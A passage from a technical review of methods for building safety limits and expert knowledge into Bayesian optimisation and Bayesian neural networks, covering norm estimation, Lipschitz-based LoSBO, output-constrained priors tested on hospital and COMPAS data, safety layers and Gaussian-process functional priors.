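If engineers cannot state the norm, software might estimate it during tuning. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions consistent with the trials so far, computes their norms, and sets the bound above the average, with a margin to allow for the limited number generated. The method works if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. The paper acknowledges that some true functions violate this condition, especially those with a very large norm when there are few measurements.

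*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with a stricter rule. The software generates 1,000 random functions that pass close to the measured scores, sets aside some of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as the bound. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because a single norm for the whole range would make the search needlessly slow if the function were steep only in unsafe regions that the machine never enters.

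In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low for two. On a function with a norm of 5, the method found the best safe setting, while SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1 and failed to find the best safe setting when it was 25. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

These results depend on how the software generates its random functions. The proof requires the true function's norm to come from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to placing a prior on the true function. In their experiments, the software used 500 bumps for each function on the full range of settings and fewer for the smaller regions, and limited the random heights to between −1 and 1. An engineer would find it no easier to justify that limit than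 to state the norm. The 200 test functions were also random sums of bumps, so the test provides little evidence about a machine whose function has a different form. Even if the assumption holds, the parameters they used guarantee safety with a probability of only about 0.89.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, rely less on random functions. They fit a curve through the function's values on finer and finer grids and extrapolate the growth of the curve's norm to an infinitely fine grid. In 16 tests with a known norm, their estimated upper bound fell below the true value only once, by about 0.002%. But the method needs hundreds of noise-free measurements for one setting and thousands for two, and all of them must be safe. This is possible when engineers want to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation, because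 they can compute the slow controller's output as often as they like. The method doesn't suit safe exploration on a machine such as a drone, because an engineer who could safely fly the drone at every point on a fine grid would have no need to explore cautiously.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops the norm and accepts some unsafe trials. The engineer sets the maximum share of unsafe trials, and the software becomes more or less cautious as results come in. The limit holds for any function if the safety measurements are free of noise. If they are noisy, the engineer must also state how likely large errors are. A limit of 5% over 200 flights would permit ten unsafe ones, which may be acceptable for a cheap drone in a net but not for a drone flying over a crowd.

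### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on quantities that engineers already use. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), requires the Lipschitz bound L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a tested setting scored y, then LoSBO treats a setting at distance d as safe when

y − E − L × d ≥ h

Suppose a tested setting has a measured score of y, the measurement error is at most E, and the true score can change by at most L per unit of distance. The true score at a new setting d units away is then at least y − E − L × d. If both limits are correct and this value is no lower than the safety threshold, the new setting is certain to be safe. For example, if a drone scores 1, the threshold is 0, E is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the software may move up to 1.8 units.

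The Gaussian process still helps choose among the safe settings, but it no longer affects which settings count as safe. A poor prior can waste flights without making any of them dangerous, and the engineer can adjust β freely during tuning.

In the experiments with 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start exploring. On average it achieved 91% of the possible improvement over the safety threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it does not on some unusual functions. They calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so their results show how well LoSBO works when the engineer is right about the slope, but not how often engineers are right.

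Tokmak and colleagues object that both limits are usually unknown and that a Lipschitz bound is about as hard to estimate from data as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that data from the machine won't solve this, because the engineer would need safe trials to collect them. They expect the bound to come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Stenger and colleagues call this "not trivial", though they report that one group has used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller.

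Some machines have no useful slope limit. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has almost vanished if a is 0.9999, but it has grown about 22,000-fold if a is 1.0001. A Lipschitz bound that covered both values would be so large that LoSBO could hardly move from its starting point. An expert might know that such an abrupt change exists without knowing the value of a at which it occurs.

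For smoother machines, the slope is much easier to elicit than the norm. An analyst can ask the engineer for the most the score could change if the setting were raised by one unit. The engineer can think of other drones, and the analyst can check similar answers against old flight records, as with calibration questions. The answer still needs a safety margin, because it is a judgement about an extreme and about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies failed their calibration tests. The engineer can at least see how much the margin restricts the software. Doubling L in the drone example halves the distance that the software may move, from 1.8 units to 0.9.

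The data can also show that the stated slope limit is too low. If two settings one unit apart score 1.0 and 0.2, errors of up to 0.1 in each score explain at most 0.2 of the difference. The true score must have changed by at least 0.6, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5. LoSBO does not make this check, but an engineer could easily add it and stop the flights if the data violate the limit. Passing the check would not prove the limit correct, because the function may be steeper at settings the drone has not yet tried.

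## Forbidden outputs written into a small network's prior

Doctors can often state directly what a network should output. For example, an intensive-care patient with high lactate and low bicarbonate in the blood should receive treatment for low blood pressure. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) turned such rules into priors in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* and tested them on hospital, court and credit records. They compared the results only with ordinary Bayesian networks, but later work added a comparison with a penalty.

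### A rule as a factor in the prior

Each rule covers a region of inputs and gives, for every input in it, a set of required or forbidden outputs. The prior starts from the usual Gaussian p(w) and multiplies it by a score for how well the network obeys the rule at T inputs sampled from the region:

p_C(w) ∝ p(w) × ∏ₜ g(f_w(xₜ) | xₜ)

Here f_w(xₜ) is the network's output at the t-th sampled input, and g is high for permitted outputs and low for forbidden ones. Standard methods for approximating a posterior still work, because p_C simply replaces p(w).

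In the hospital task, the network outputs a probability p that the patient needs treatment. With the settings that Yang and colleagues chose, the score at each sampled input is proportional to p³⁹(1 − p), which is largest at p = 39/40. That expression is also the likelihood of 39 treated patients and one untreated patient with those readings, so the prior has the same effect as adding 40 imaginary patients to the training data at every sampled input.

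When the output is a number and the expert knows which values it must not take, the score has an exponential form:

g(y | x) ∝ exp(−γ × ∏ᵢ s(hᵢ(x, y)))

An output is forbidden if hᵢ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every i. The function s(z) = ¼(1 − tanh τ₀z)(1 − tanh τ₁z) is a smooth switch, close to 1 well inside the forbidden range and close to 0 well outside it. In their toy experiments, Yang and colleagues set γ to 10,000, τ₀ to 15 and τ₁ to 2. Suppose a rule forbids outputs of 3 or more, so that h = 3 − y. The negative logarithm of the score then acts as a penalty at each sampled input:

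| Output | Under the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | permitted | 0.29 |
| 2.8 | permitted | 7.7 |
| 2.9 | permitted | 190 |
| 3.0 | forbidden | 2,500 |
| 3.2 | forbidden | 6,900 |

The rule permits an output of 2.9, but the prior makes a network about e¹⁹⁰ times less probable if it produces that output at just one sampled input. The expert's limit of 3 does not imply this penalty.

To say whether a prior obeys a rule well enough, Yang and colleagues define satisfaction up to ε. A network with a given prior ε-satisfies a rule if, for every input x in the region,

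P(output is permitted | x) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability averages over the prior. A hard constraint has ε = 0.

A second version of the prior, the amortised one, is fitted directly to this definition. The software gives each weight its own bell curve and adjusts the centres and widths until the prior predictive distribution obeys the rule as well as possible. Engineers can then reuse the fitted prior on any number of datasets. This is predictive elicitation applied to a neural network, and it has the same ambiguity as the braking example. A 1% probability of violation could mean that every network breaks the rule 1% of the time, or that one network in a hundred always breaks it. Training data could make the violations more probable only in the second case.

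### 405,000 hospital records

For the hospital task, Yang and colleagues used 405,000 hourly records from intensive care, each with 8 features such as blood pressure, age and urine output. The network predicted whether doctors gave drugs or fluids for low blood pressure. Two rules required treatment, one for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate, the other for patients with high creatinine, high urea nitrogen and low urine output.

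| | Ordinary Bayesian network | With the rules in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled points that break a rule | 0.783 | 0.136 |
| Test accuracy | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| Test F1 score | 0.222 | 0.290 |

The F1 score combines the share of recommended treatments that doctors gave with the share of doctors' treatments that the network recommended. It is more informative than accuracy here because most records show no treatment. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which means about 2,200 more errors on 69,000 test records, though Yang and colleagues describe it as maintained. Some of these errors may be cases where the doctors did not follow the rule.

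The ordinary network broke the rules so often partly because Yang and colleagues had removed every patient covered by the rules from the training data. They wanted to show that a prior can supply knowledge the data lack, and theirs clearly did. A hospital would normally keep those patients in the training data, though, so the benefit there may be much smaller.

An earlier workshop paper by Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019), *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried both versions with a rule that patients with a mean blood pressure below 65 should receive treatment. Without those patients in the training data, the prior reduced violations from 0.117 to 0.039. With them, it reduced violations only from 0.132 to 0.126. (The column headings in the results table appear to be swapped, since the text attributes the large reduction to the version without those patients.)

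In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 task on newer records from the same hospital and did not mention any such removal. They wrote the rule as a loss φ, which measures how far the predicted probability of treatment falls below 1 for patients covered by the rule, and fitted a bell-curve prior over the weights that favours networks with a low φ. Before training, networks drawn from this prior had an average φ of 0.0006, compared with 0.287 under an ordinary prior. After training on 2,000 hourly records, the figures were 0.1619 and 0.1624, so the prior's advantage had almost disappeared. Sam and colleagues suggest that the training labels already contained most of what the rule could add.

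Even the best of these results does not establish a value of ε. The violation rate of 0.136 is a share of 5,000 sampled points, while the definition must hold at every point. A network that gave treatment a probability of 0.51 throughout the region would recommend it every time and have no violations, but it would satisfy the rule only with ε = 0.49. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the 2020 paper, pointed out this gap between the definition and the algorithm and asked for an upper bound on ε. Sampling enough points to close the gap also gets harder with more input features.

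### Rules that the data contradict

In the court task, the data and the rule conflicted. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against African Americans. Yang and colleagues trained networks on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had labelled each one as high risk. The rule instead required the prediction to match whether the person had reoffended within two years. They used the amortised prior and measured the results on the training data.

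| | Ordinary, race included | Constrained, race included | Ordinary, race left out | Constrained, race left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American defendants predicted high risk | 35.5% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 20.3% |
| Other defendants predicted high risk | 10.8% | 30.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| Agreement with the COMPAS labels | 83.7% | 70.8% | 83.5% | 73.4% |

When race was an input to the network, the constraint nearly closed the gap between the groups, mostly by almost tripling the share of other defendants that the network predicted to be high risk. Yang and colleagues expected the loss of accuracy, since a network that matches biased labels less often may be better.

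After fitting the prior to the rule, Yang and colleagues manually reduced its variance parameters by a factor of 30 to 40 before combining it with the data. This narrowed the prior's bell curves, which kept the network's weights closer to values that fit the rule. A smaller reduction would have given the COMPAS labels more influence, and the appendix doesn't explain the choice of factor.

A ban on treating defendants differently by race is meant to hold regardless of the data, but a ban written as a soft prior would weaken as biased records accumulate. In a toy hiring problem, the network learned a fair rule from unfair data, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the weak evidence provided by a small dataset. A larger dataset with the same bias could have reversed the result.

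*Bayesian Constraint Relaxation* (2018) considers a mistaken belief instead, that an unknown quantity lies below 1 when its true value is 1.2. Under a hard constraint, the posterior concentrates near 1 as data arrive. Relaxing the constraint replaces the hard limit with a factor exp(−d/λ), where d is the distance beyond the limit and λ is 0.01. If the measurements average 1.2 and each has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable value stays at 1 for the first 500 measurements and reaches 1.19 after 10,000. An analyst who sees the posterior concentrate near a hard limit has a reason to question the rule. There is no such sign when the rule excludes one of two separate hypotheses, as with the forbidden function whose prior probability is zero.

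### Comparison with a penalty

As with other priors, the MAP estimate under the constrained prior is a network trained with a penalty, so any advantage over penalised training has to come from averaging over networks and estimating uncertainty. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) notes the same correspondence for a prior that favours similar outputs for images of the same class. *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference* (2022) takes an existing method that penalises distance from a permitted set and turns the penalty into a prior, to add uncertainty to the method's single answer.

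Sam and colleagues compared the two approaches in an appendix. Besides the hospital task, they used images of digits with a misleading patch in the background, where the rule was to ignore the background, and a double pendulum with friction, where the rule was that its energy never increases.

| | Rule in the prior | Penalty, one network | Penalty, several networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: violation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
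| Digits: accuracy | 78.2% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Hospital: violation | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.162 |
| Pendulum: violation | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 |
| Pendulum: prediction error | 0.0041 | 0.186 | 0.00032 |

The prior reduced violations most on the pendulum, the penalty reduced them most on the digits, and the hospital results were nearly equal. Sam and colleagues conclude that penalising φ directly seems more effective at lowering it. The last column also shows that engineers can average several penalised networks without using a prior. They have to apply the penalty in every training run, but they need to fit the prior only once. Sam and colleagues also transferred a fitted prior to larger networks without using φ again, which would help a hospital that cannot share the patient data behind a rule.

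The evidence that the constraint improves uncertainty is mixed. In the toy experiments, the constrained network's uncertainty narrowed near the rule's region and stayed wide elsewhere, as it should. In the 2019 paper's test on human movement, the network predicted shoulder angles a sixth of a second ahead. The rule forbade angles outside the range seen across all the recordings, so the limits came from data rather than an anatomist. The probability of an impossible pose fell from 18.4% to less than 0.001%, but the test error rose by 66%. The log likelihood of the test data, which measures how much probability the network gave to what actually happened, fell from 101 to −684. A fall of this size means the constrained network's uncertainty was a much worse guide to its errors, although Yang and colleagues call the two networks' predictive performance similar.

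Averaging can break a rule that every network obeys. In another toy test, the output had to avoid the range from 1 to 2.5 for inputs between −1 and 1. Some of the sampled networks passed above the forbidden range and others passed below it. If half output 3 and the other half 0.5, the average is 1.75, which is forbidden. Similarly, if a car can pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, averaging the two routes could steer it into the pedestrian. A single penalised network would produce only one of the routes. *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference* avoids this problem by assuming that the permitted set is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members.

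### Discarding the networks that break the rule

Engineers who sample many networks, rather than train a single one, can test each against the rule and discard those that fail, a procedure called rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues tried this with the same forbidden range. All 100 networks sampled from the ordinary posterior failed, but only 4% of those sampled from the constrained posterior did, even though the prior applied the rule at just five inputs.

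In principle, discarding sampled networks that violate the constraint from the ordinary posterior gives exactly the posterior under a hard constraint. The constrained prior makes this practical. If the 100 ordinary samples were independent, the result would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such networks satisfy the constraint, and the true share could be one in a million. An engineer might then have to sample a million networks to keep one, whereas the constrained posterior yields 96 usable networks from 100 samples.

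The test used a network with ten hidden units, one input and one output. Discarding every network that breaks the rule makes the rule a hard constraint, which no data can correct. The remaining networks are guaranteed to obey it only at the tested inputs.

### Where the strictness comes from

Yang and colleagues chose the features for the hospital task after consulting medical opinion, and they thank a doctor for discussions of the task. Sam and colleagues took their thresholds for lactate and bicarbonate from published normal ranges. Medical knowledge determined the rule in both cases, but neither group asked a doctor how strongly to believe it. Yang and colleagues list their strictness settings without saying how they chose them. Sam and colleagues set strictness to 1 for the hospital task and chose it by performance on validation data for the other tasks. They also tuned how much weight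 the prior had in training, trying values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ for the hospital task.

An analyst could have elicited the hospital setting by asking the doctor how many of 40 imaginary patients ought to receive treatment, and how many real cases it would take to change her mind. But she would need to know T, the number of sampled inputs, because each one adds another 40 imaginary patients. With 100 sampled inputs, the prior counts as 4,000 patients. Yang and colleagues' 2019 exponential prior averages the violation over the sampled inputs, which removes the dependence on T.

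The credit task shows what can go wrong when nobody translates a setting back into plain terms. The rule was to predict no financial distress for borrowers under 35, even those who had used much of their available credit. At each sampled input, the settings correspond to nine imaginary borrowers who avoided financial distress and −0.95 who experienced it, a negative count that no lender could have intended.

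Enforcing several rules at once is harder still, because the weights that set their strictness interact. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, fitted a curve that had to stay above one bound, stay below another and never decrease. They adapted the method of Yang and colleagues and tried six combinations of weights for the three rules. With each combination, the curve broke at least one rule at 67 to 86 of 200 test points, although some of the violations were tiny. Raising the weight on the third rule from 4 to 8 removed its violations but pushed the curve through the upper bound.

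Huang and colleagues' own method places the constraint on the posterior. The user sets a limit on the expected violation of each rule. During training, the software raises a rule's weight whenever the current posterior exceeds that limit, with larger increases for larger excesses. The weights of the three rules rose from 1 to 4.4, 14.4 and 6.4, and no test point broke a rule. An expert can state a limit such as "at most 1% of outputs may fall outside this range" much more easily than a weight of 14.4. The limit also remains effective as data accumulate, because the weight rises as far as necessary, so the method suits rules that are meant as orders. However, the result no longer follows from a prior and Bayes' theorem, so the weights do not describe anyone's belief about the task.

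Another option is to put a prior on how strictly the network must follow a rule. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) does this for a lithium-ion battery model that has to satisfy one equation for voltages and one for heat. Suppose the network predicts a total heat of 10 and two parts of 6 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The parts add up to 11, so the method raises the total and lowers each part by a third, which makes the parts add up to the total. If the rule has a tolerance, expressed as a variance of 3, the corrections are half as large.

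The software learns the tolerance from data. For both rules, the prior on the log tolerance had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean for the voltage rule was −11.21, which is very strict. For the heat rule, it was −1.99, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Marsh and colleagues interpret the heat rule's tolerance as slack that reflects measurement noise, but its posterior is almost identical to its prior, so the data may not have informed it. Median violations of the heat rule still fell by a factor of more than 10,000, compared with more than 100 for the voltage rule.

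A learned tolerance makes sense for a law of physics that noisy sensors obscure, but it would be risky for a safety rule. Software trained on records from operators who often break the rule would learn to enforce it loosely.

### Rules enforced by construction

A programmer could enforce the hospital rules without a prior, using an if-statement that recommends treatment whenever the readings meet the conditions. This would eliminate violations but leave the predictions for everyone else unchanged, so patients just above and just below the lactate threshold could get opposite recommendations. With a prior, the rule also affects predictions for similar patients, and evidence can correct a bad threshold. The choice depends on whether the doctors trust the rule too much to accept a violation rate of 0.136 in exchange for these benefits.

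Many rules about continuous outputs are too complicated for an if-statement, so researchers have built them into the network's last layers. In *SLP-ProbHard* (Bekele and D'Oria, 2026), the network draws random numbers and a fixed formula turns them into a permitted output. For predicted river flows that must never decrease from one level to the next, for example, the formula replaces negative increments with zero and then adds up the increments. Every sample therefore obeys the rule, not just the average. Marsh and colleagues, by contrast, keep only the separate variances of the corrected outputs, so individual samples can still break their equations. The engineer needs an explicit formula that produces only permitted outputs, and many rules have no convenient one.

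The formula that enforces a rule also affects the probabilities of the outputs the rule permits. If an increment has a mean equal to its standard deviation before the formula sets negative values to zero, it will be exactly zero 16% of the time. A formula that made increments positive by exponentiating them would also obey the rule but would never give exactly zero. Bekele and D'Oria compared their method with projection, which replaces forbidden predictions with nearby permitted ones. Both methods obeyed the rule. Theirs had smaller errors, but the ranges from projection contained the true value closer to the intended share of the time.

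Projection works without such a formula, but it needs an exact description of the permitted set. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to keep a simulated drone from hitting the walls of a maze. At each moment, a planner with a map calculates an ellipse of safe accelerations. The layer starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the network's proposal in ten steps, and a proof guarantees that no step leaves the ellipse. Before training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. No flight with the layer did, but none of those flights reached the goal. In a later test with a trained network, 18 of 1,296 flights hit a wall without the layer and none did with it, though fewer flights with the layer reached their goal. The guarantee covers the drone's calculated motion but not gusts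 of wind.

*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) handles several rules of the form a · u ≥ c, where u is the command to the machine. If a command breaks a rule, the layer replaces it with

u + (c − a · u) × a / ‖a‖²

For example, if a robot has to accelerate away from a wall at 2 or more and the network outputs 0.5, the layer changes that component to 2 and leaves the sideways component unchanged. It applies the rules one after another, with the most important last, so that a collision rule can override a lane rule. The engineer ranks the rules but may leave some unranked, such as those for the left and right edges of a lane. Ranking the rules is easier for an expert than giving each one a probability or a penalty weight.

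The method also requires equations for how the machine responds to commands and a smooth function that measures safety in each state. It learns from demonstrations how early each rule begins to restrict the machine, so even here part of the strictness comes from data. The proof assumes that enforcing one unranked rule never breaks another. Wong and colleagues designed their navigation and robot-arm tasks to meet this condition, but driving from camera images may not meet it, so they treat safety there as an experimental result.

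## Gaussian process priors for deep networks

The rules for hospital patients and borrowers each covered a limited region of inputs. Experts can also have beliefs about a whole function, such as that braking should change smoothly with distance, or that a controller should become less certain as conditions depart from its training data. A Gaussian process, the distribution over functions from the drone example, can express both beliefs through its kernel. But exact computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Researchers have therefore looked for weight priors that make an untrained neural network behave like a chosen Gaussian process.

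### Matching a network to a Gaussian process

Tran, Rossi and colleagues search for such a prior in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*. The search resembles predictive elicitation, with a Gaussian process in place of the expert's answers. At each step, the software picks some inputs and computes the outputs there of 128 networks drawn from the current weight prior and 128 functions drawn from the Gaussian process. It then changes the weight prior slightly to bring the two sets of outputs closer together.

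The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the first set of outputs would have to move to become the second. It can also be written as

W = max over φ of ( E[φ(f)] under the Gaussian process − E[φ(f)] under the network )

where φ can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A small extra network plays the part of φ. The software trains it for 200 steps to find the largest gap, then takes one step on the weight prior.

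The simplest prior has one Gaussian for the weights of each layer and another for the biases (the constants added to each unit's total). That makes about 32 adjustable numbers for VGG16, a 16-layer image network. A hierarchical version treats the widths of the Gaussians as random. A third version uses a normalizing flow and gives every weight its own distribution, but it required too much computation for the image networks.

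Tran and colleagues tested the first two on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of three networks, with an average of five ordinary networks for comparison.

| Prior | LeNet5 | PreResNet20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed | 74.65% | 85.34% | 81.47% |
| Gaussian, matched | 75.15% | 86.86% | 83.34% |
| Hierarchical, fixed | 75.22% | 87.26% | 86.03% |
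| Hierarchical, matched | 76.51% | 88.20% | 87.03% |
| None, five networks averaged | 71.13% | 87.77% | 81.96% |

Matching helped in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. But on the two deeper networks, switching from the fixed Gaussian prior to the fixed hierarchical prior helped more than matching the Gaussian prior did, and that switch doesn't involve a Gaussian process.

The Gaussian process did not come from an expert either. Tran and colleagues call their choice "essentially heuristic". For CIFAR10 they used a typical length scale of 512. An image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if these are standardised as the appendix describes, the squared distance between two random images averages 6,144. The prior correlation between the network's scores for the two images is then about exp(−6144/512²), or 0.98, so before training the network should score a frog and an aeroplane almost identically.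 This may be a sensible way to avoid early overconfidence, but the prior contains no knowledge of the objects in the images.

Matching needs so little computation that it can run on a laptop. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues also tried all 6,561 combinations of nine values for each of four prior settings. This search found slightly better settings but took more than a day on 512 processor cores.

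### Weights that vary together

Matsubara and colleagues calculate a weight prior directly. A network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of its units, φ(w·x + b), each multiplied by an output weight. The ridgelet transform of a function f,

R[f](w, b) = ∫ ψ(w·x + b) f(x) dx

gives, up to a scaling factor, the output weight that a unit with incoming weights w and bias b needs for the sum to reproduce f. Here ψ is a function chosen to fit the nonlinearity φ. If f is a random draw from a Gaussian process, the output weights are random too. Because the transform is linear, they jointly follow a bell curve whose covariances can be computed from the kernel. Two units with similar incoming weights get similar output weights, which a prior with independent weights cannot express.

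This ridgelet prior needs no training data and no search, and Matsubara and colleagues prove bounds on its error for a finite number of units. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept and suggest that practical versions would have to use fewer units.

Correlations between weights also seem to matter in deeper networks. In *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024) fitted 100 networks to 100 functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Each network had four hidden layers and 7,801 weights, and all started from nearly the same weights so that the results were comparable. The fitted weights had heavy tails, but reproducing their correlations mattered more than reproducing the tails. Even this small network has about 30 million pairs of weights, so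 Ghorbanian and colleagues keep only a compressed summary of the correlations. To learn from real data, they train each network with a penalty for moving away from its own draw from the prior.

### Penalising distance between functions

*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) does without a weight prior. It trains a distribution q over networks to maximise

E[log p(D | f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

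where p is the prior over functions, for example a Gaussian process. The first term rewards networks that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the logarithm of q's probability divided by p's. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as q moves away from the prior.

The KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the KL divergence between their outputs at those inputs. Nobody can check every set, so the software uses randomly chosen ones. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, sampling from the posterior under a matched weight prior gave better predictions than this method on most of the regression datasets.

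### One wide layer with a learned nonlinearity

A network with one very wide hidden layer is close to a Gaussian process already, because its output is a sum of many independent random terms. Its kernel is

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = σ_b² + σ_w² × E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]

where h(x) is the total that enters a hidden unit, and σ_b² and σ_w² are the prior variances of the output bias and, after scaling for width, the output weights. Tran and colleagues adjusted only the weight priors. The formula shows that changing the nonlinearity φ changes the kernel too. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, therefore learn φ along with the prior variances, using a tiny network of five units to represent it. They also use a version of the Wasserstein distance with an exact formula for Gaussian distributions. At a single input it is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so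 there is no need to train an extra network to measure it.

They conclude that one wide layer can match or outperform the deep networks of Tran and colleagues, both before and after training. Their table supports this only for the networks before training. On a one-dimensional curve, the wide network's prior was 7.02 from the target, closer than the 7.49 to 8.14 for networks with three hidden layers. After training, the wide network was 10.76 from the correct posterior, farther than the deep networks' 5.61 to 6.81.

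A longer paper by the same three researchers, *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2024), is more favourable. It reports that the wide layer gave better predictions on such a curve, including in a gap between the data points. On Boston house prices, a layer of 128 units had a typical error of 2.83, against 2.84 for the deep network. Matching the deep network with a much simpler one is useful, but it is a weaker result than outperforming it, as claimed. On a dataset of about two million electricity readings, the typical error was 0.0549, against 0.0566 for a standard approximate Gaussian process.

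### Functions that nobody intended

This effort is needed because simple weight priors often imply unreasonable functions. Tran and colleagues drew weights for LeNet5 from a standard Gaussian prior and ran the untrained networks on images of handwritten digits. Each network assigned nearly all the images to a single digit. The predictions looked fairly uniform when averaged over 200 networks, so an expert who checked only the average would have missed the problem. Tran and colleagues also found that functions drawn from such a prior flatten into horizontal lines as layers are added.

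Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain another unintended effect. A unit that computes φ(wx + b) is centred at x = −b/w. If w and b have independent standard Gaussian priors, half of all units are centred between −1 and 1, and only about 6% are centred outside the range −10 to 10. The network can therefore bend much more easily near zero than elsewhere. Measuring distance from the back of the car instead of the front would change the prior, even if the engineer's beliefs stayed the same.

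Matching fixes some of this, and the untrained LeNet5 networks then spread their predictions over all ten digits. Coker and colleagues instead redesign the network to use bump-shaped units spread evenly over a chosen region. Adding bumps makes each one narrower, so the user can set the length scale without affecting the size of the outputs. The design has only one hidden layer.

In *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks*, Raj, Cui and colleagues (2023) keep the simple weight prior and add the expert's belief as if it were an observation. For instance, the expert might state what share of a classifier's predictions should be uncertain. The researchers argue that a weight prior already implies a distribution over outputs, and that one quantity cannot have two priors. The imaginary patients in the hospital task had a similar role to this added observation.

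### Ten values per input

Matching and function-space training both compare functions only at sampled inputs. Coker and colleagues point out that agreement is therefore only approximate inside the sampled region and not guaranteed outside it. Sendera and colleagues matched a network to a Gaussian process on inputs between −3 and 3. When they moved to ranges far from this one, the network's distance from the Gaussian process rose and its functions no longer resembled those of the process.

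Sampling more widely quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A grid with ten values per input has 10⁸ points for the eight features of the hospital task and 10¹⁰⁰ points for 100 features. For CIFAR10, whose input space has 3,072 dimensions, Tran and colleagues compared functions at 32 training images per step.

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, so a match on training images should be enough for ordinary test images. But a safety prior matters most in situations missing from the training data, where the network's prior depends on whatever the matched weights happen to produce.

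Sendera and colleagues partly solve this by making φ a sum of sines and cosines, which repeats forever instead of flattening out or growing. Their matched prior then kept its properties far outside the training range. This extends a general belief about smoothness and uncertainty to every input, but it would not extend a belief about one particular place, such as how a car should behave near a school.

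Another approach avoids matching. Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten (2022), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values*, combine a trained Bayesian network with a separate belief about the output at each input, for example from a physical model of proteins. If the network predicts μ₁ with variance v₁ and the belief is μ₂ with variance v₂, the combined prediction is

(μ₁/v₁ + μ₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

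Suppose a physical model gives a braking force of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The combined prediction is 4.8. The software applies the formula only when a prediction is needed, so it works at any input without a grid. But the network's standard deviation must be large where its predictions are unreliable. If the network predicted 8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the result would be 7.8, and the physical model would have almost no influence.

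### A divergence that is always infinite

A more basic problem with function-space training is that its KL divergence can be infinite. A straight line, for example, has two weights, and its value at x = 1 is always exactly halfway between its values at 0 and 2. Under most Gaussian processes, the probability that three values line up so exactly is zero. The KL divergence divides by that probability, so it is infinite here.

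*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same happens with almost all common neural networks. If one chooses more inputs than a network has weights, the network can produce only a small subset of the possible combinations of outputs at those inputs. A Gaussian process with a typical kernel gives that subset zero probability. By Cromwell's rule, someone who held this prior could never come to believe that any such network was correct. The paper also shows that the divergence between two networks with one hidden layer is infinite if they use the ReLU nonlinearity and have different widths.

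They add that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process very well. The problem is the KL divergence, which can be infinite even when the mismatch is tiny. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it changes only slightly when the outputs move slightly. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) modifies the KL divergence so that it stays finite.

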